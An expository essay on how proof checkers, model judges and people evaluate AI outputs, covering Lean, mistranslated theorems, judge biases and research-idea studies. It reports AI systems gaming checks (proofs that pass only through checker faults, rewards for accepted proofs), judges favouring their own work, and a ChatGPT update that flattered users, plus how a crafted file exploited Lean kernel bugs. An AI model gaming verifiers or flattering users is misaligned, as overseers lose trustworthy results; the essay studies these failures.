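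Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main worry is of this kind. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and users feel they know something without having judged it. They say the harm remains even when the answers are accurate. This is convincing for the student, and for citizens deciding how to vote. It is less convincing for a patient who accepts a laboratory's blood result, because the patient wants the right treatment and doesn't need to repeat the analysis. Quattrociocchi and colleagues might answer that we can only trust a source that can form and revise beliefs, but the machine that analyses the blood has no beliefs either.

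## How well machines and people judge the outputs

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that mathematicians who check a proof by hand often find a small error, rebuild the argument and then find another. A proof checker spares them most of this work. It leaves less to judgement than any other evaluator of language models' outputs, but model judges and people still have to evaluate what it can't settle.

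### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". For example, one simple theorem is that if A and B are true, then B and A are true. Its proof is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B as a pair and returns the pair in the opposite order. The checker works out the function's type and compares it with the theorem. A proof of a research result is the same sort of expression, but much longer.

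A small program called the kernel makes this comparison and, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing else. Mathematicians and language models usually write proofs with tactics, which are programs that construct the expression for them. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in the tactic can't make a false theorem pass. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof, or whether they guessed it.

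The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that Ramana Kumar had discovered, which let a specially written program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Kumar used it in a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated, but bets that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers. One defence is to run several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Kumar showed that one file can still defeat this defence by exploiting a different bug in each kernel.

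An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a trick, but Lean's guidance on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. This is sensible, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for proofs that pass by mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that an older version of Lean reported as successful although they had never passed the kernel's normal check.

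### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof proves the formal statement, and somebody has to write that statement. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example from first-year analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. It must also have at least one member here.) If the function is f and the set is K, the conclusion is

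∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

In words, there is a point x in K such that, for every point y in K, f(y) is at most f(x). A translator might swap the two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every":

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

The swapped version claims only that for every point y there is some point x where f is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y proves this. Similarly, every whole number has one at least as large, namely itself, but no whole number is at least as large as all the others. Lean would accept a very short proof of the swapped version. A mathematician might notice that this proof never uses the continuity of f, but a program that counts proved theorems would count it as a success.

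Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that nobody can overdraw a bank account, and writes

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting them never gives less than 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If both amounts are natural numbers, the statement is provable even when someone withdraws $300 from an account containing $200.

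Contradictory assumptions cause a different problem, because any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case involving the Fresnel integrals, functions that physicists use to describe diffraction. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language passed as faithful, but a review of the proof showed that the assumptions contradicted one another. The project now tests for this automatically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and trying the same proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the original conclusion.

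Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in about 10,000 formal problems from various versions of five collections used to test theorem provers. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases proved the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. These counts are not error rates, because the same problem may occur in several versions. The faults can make a prover look better or worse than it is, since a misstated problem may be trivial or impossible.

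A translator can also hide a mistake by correcting it, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. If a student claims that x² > x for every number x, and the translator adds the condition x > 1, Lean will accept the corrected claim and nobody will learn that the student was wrong.

Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a formal statement by its consequences. A model suggests claims that should follow from the original theorem and claims that shouldn't, and Lean tries to derive each one from the formal version. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, this method caught 89.6% of deliberately introduced faults, compared with 63.3% for a model judge. However, their definition of faithfulness has a logical problem. They call a statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to what the mathematician meant, but any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each can be proved whatever one assumes.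 By that definition, the version with swapped quantifiers is faithful. The method can presumably distinguish it from the original only because Lean gets 30 seconds for each derivation, which is enough to derive an obvious consequence but not to prove a substantial theorem.

No proof checker can determine whether a theorem matters. Lean would accept a valid refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis just as it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant, and adds that "Wanting isn't obviously a thing you can outsource." Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages, but the definitions it uses need checking too.

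*Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed its tests and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Tests could not have shown this because they try only some inputs. But *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file that triggers a memory error in the underlying software Lean programs use to read files, which the proofs about the compression code did not cover.

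### Model judges

*FaithSieve* (2026) prints a detailed prompt that tells a model to check strictly whether a Lean statement matches a step in an ordinary proof. The model scores several aspects separately, each as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. One aspect is whether the mathematical objects are the same, and another covers the direction of implications and the order of quantifiers. The statement passes only if the total and every critical score exceed a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four aspects and the threshold is 0.7. The theorem with swapped quantifiers might score 1, 1, 1 and 0.25, which averages 0.81, but it would fail because the critical score for implications and quantifiers is only 0.25.

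To compare a judge's verdicts with people's, researchers often use a measure called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mohammad and Sheikh asked two experts whether each of 384 formal statements written by a model was faithful. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model judge's kappa with the experts was 0.58. If chance agreement was 50%, the experts agreed with each other on about 90% of the statements, and the model judge agreed with them on about 79%. Mohammad and Sheikh's test by consequences reached a kappa of 0.77, nearly as high as the experts' kappa with each other.

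How well model judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. The model that Ríos-García and colleagues used to label agents' reasoning was about as reliable as experts, but research proposals are much harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues tested whether five model judges could tell expert reviewers' highest-rated ideas from their lowest-rated ones. The judges were right between 43.3% and 53.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Those judges ran on models that are now old, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also reports that judges vary substantially from task to task, so developers have to check them against people each time. It cites evidence that reviews written by models concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than experts' reviews do.

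Judges also respond to irrelevant details, such as the order of two answers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two research ideas had done better in experiments. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted a model as correct only if it picked the better idea both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one that tosses a coin each time scores 25%. Standard models scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That score could come from a judge that answers consistently but can't tell which idea is better, or from one that has some ability to tell but is often swayed by the order.

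Wen and colleagues trained a model on past results, then tested it for other biases. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, but its accuracy held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

Models can also favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good, and that this preference grew stronger as a model got better at recognising its own writing. Developers who use the same model to write and to judge therefore have reason to distrust its scores.

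A judge can miss a fault because it lacks the means to detect it. Zhang and Li found that model judges, like the benchmark's own scoring, could reward answers that ignored changed evidence. Less is known about how well judges detect incoherence, since *Moving LLM evaluation forward* found no large benchmark for it in 2025.

### Models that correct themselves

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to review their own answers to reasoning problems, without telling them which answers were wrong. Overall, the models did no better, and they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This finding no longer holds for problems with checkable answers.

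Training that rewards right answers can teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Attempts in which the model notices and fixes a mistake are more likely to end in the right answer, so the training makes this behavior more common, even though nobody has shown the model how to do it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way in early 2025, the model's accuracy on a competition-mathematics exam rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its written reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps. In a sense the feedback still comes from outside, but it comes during training, and the finished model can correct itself without it.

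The method depends on bad reasoning rarely reaching the right answer. Wen and colleagues tried something similar with their research ideas. They had GPT-4.1 explain which idea would win, kept only the reasoning that led to correct predictions, and trained the model on it. Accuracy did not improve (51.4% before training, 48.0% after). They suspect that GPT-4.1's reasoning was poor in the first place. Bad reasoning seldom produces a number like 1,729 by chance, but it picks the right one of two options about half the time, so the filter keeps much of the bad reasoning. Training the same model directly on the outcomes, without any reasoning, raised its accuracy to 77.0%.

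Outside feedback still helps when it is specific. Mohammad and Sheikh started with a model that mistranslated 19.4% of theorems. They reduced this to about 14% by generating several translations and choosing the one that did best on their tests. When they also showed the model a test its translation had failed, the rate fell to 10.3%.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

People have trouble judging research ideas too. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote a proposal, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers rated all the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human writers' ideas. The human writers may not have submitted their best work, since 37 of them thought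 of their idea on the spot.

A novel idea may still fail when someone tries it. To test this, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea from either a person or the model. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing the source of the idea. The table gives the average scores for 19 ideas from people and 24 from the model.

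| Score (1–10) | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas led on every measure before the experiments and trailed on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. But the scores of the model's ideas fell more, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time on three of the four measures and 2.5% of the time on novelty.

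The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the verdict depended entirely on the results. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Selection may also have contributed to the fall. The agent had generated thousands of rough ideas and used a model judge to pick the most promising. Anyone who picks the best-looking of many candidates will pick some because they look better than they are.

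The proposals all concerned ways of prompting language models, and newer models may have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the reviewers' difficulty in predicting how an idea would turn out doesn't depend on the model. On most measures, experts' initial scores for an idea were only weakly related to its final scores.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the first study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% for papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Reviewers of conference papers can see results, which probably accounts for part of the difference. These figures cover only the top and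 bottom quarters, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

Wen and colleagues compared a model with five experts on 45 pairs of ideas whose results were already known. The task was to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The model, which had been trained on past results and could search for earlier papers, was right on 29. A difference of seven pairs is small, but the model was also right 77% of the time on a much larger set of 1,585 pairs. It had trained on 6,000 pairs, whereas experts see the results of relatively few ideas in a career. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that models trained on past outcomes still do best at this task, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the method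 to much smaller models.

### Fluent errors and flattering answers

People looking for mistakes can miss them when an answer is well written. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment in which three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts then assessed the same answers and compared their findings with the academics'.

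The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or out of date. They also confused criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. Some questions in the last round were about things that did not exist. When asked what had changed in a new UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this.

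The study is a set of observations by a small team, so it can't show how often people miss such errors. It also didn't isolate the effect of length by giving evaluators a short and a long version of the same content. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Mark Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate. This resembles the slight preference for length that Wen and colleagues found in their model.

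People also like to hear that they are right. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's choices sometimes scored such an answer higher too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. People who tried the update before its release had generally liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

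### Who judges better at what

| Task | What machines judge better | What people judge better |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Code | Whether it passes its tests or meets a formal specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Empirical claim, before a test | No clear advantage in accuracy | Which of their own predictions to trust |
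| Research idea, before a test | Which of two ideas will work, after training on past outcomes | No clear advantage |
| Literary text | No clear advantage | Quality, if the readers are experts |

For empirical claims, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from descriptions of the set-ups. The fifteen models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and the experts about 20%. Both were far too inaccurate to replace the experiments.

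The experts were, however, much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues also asked both groups to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts' predictions were correct about 5% of the time when they rated an outcome unpredictable and about 80% when they rated it highly predictable. The models' predictions were correct about 20% of the time regardless of their ratings. A laboratory could therefore use an expert's ratings, but not a model's, to skip some experiments. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may be better at judging what they can predict.

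Judgments of literary texts depend on who is asked. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that ordinary readers could not tell AI-written poems from poems by well-known poets, and tended to rate the AI's higher. The same year, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared language models' assessments of short stories with those of creative-writing experts and found no positive correlation. Both studies used models that are now old. No later experiment or proof can show whether ordinary readers or experts are right about a poem, so one can only ask more readers, or ask the same readers again years later.

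### Judging together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the better judge and to worsen them when the machine was.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a person overrules it on 20 of them. If the model was wrong on 12 of those 20, the person corrects 12 answers and spoils 8, and the total rises to 84. If it was wrong on only 8, the total falls to 76. The person can raise the total without being more accurate than the model overall, as long as more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

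Having a person select from a model's research ideas produced a modest gain. In Si and colleagues' first study, proposals that the model wrote and a person selected averaged 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the model's own selection and 4.68 for people's proposals. But reviewers gave these scores before anyone had run the experiments, so the scores show only that the person could predict what reviewers would like. Combining several people's judgments did not help much either. In Wen and colleagues' test, the majority vote of five experts was less accurate than the best expert on each topic. Those best experts would together have got 27 of the 45 pairs right, though nobody could have identified them in advance.

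Dividing the work between a program and an expert is more promising than averaging opinions. Mohammad and Sheikh's program gives each formal statement a score between 0 and 1. It accepts those with at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78 and sends the rest to an expert. The expert therefore reviews the statements the program is least certain about, but doesn't see the mistakes it makes with confidence.

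In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's cases, the theorem to translate was about groups. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, as adding 3 can be undone by subtracting 3. The theorem was that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two different elements to the same one. The translator replaced groups with monoids, in which undoing need not be possible, and the program passed the result as faithful. The new statement is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers gives 0 only for (0, 0), but it gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). A second automatic test flagged the switch from groups to monoids, but it took a counterexample to show that the switch made the theorem false.
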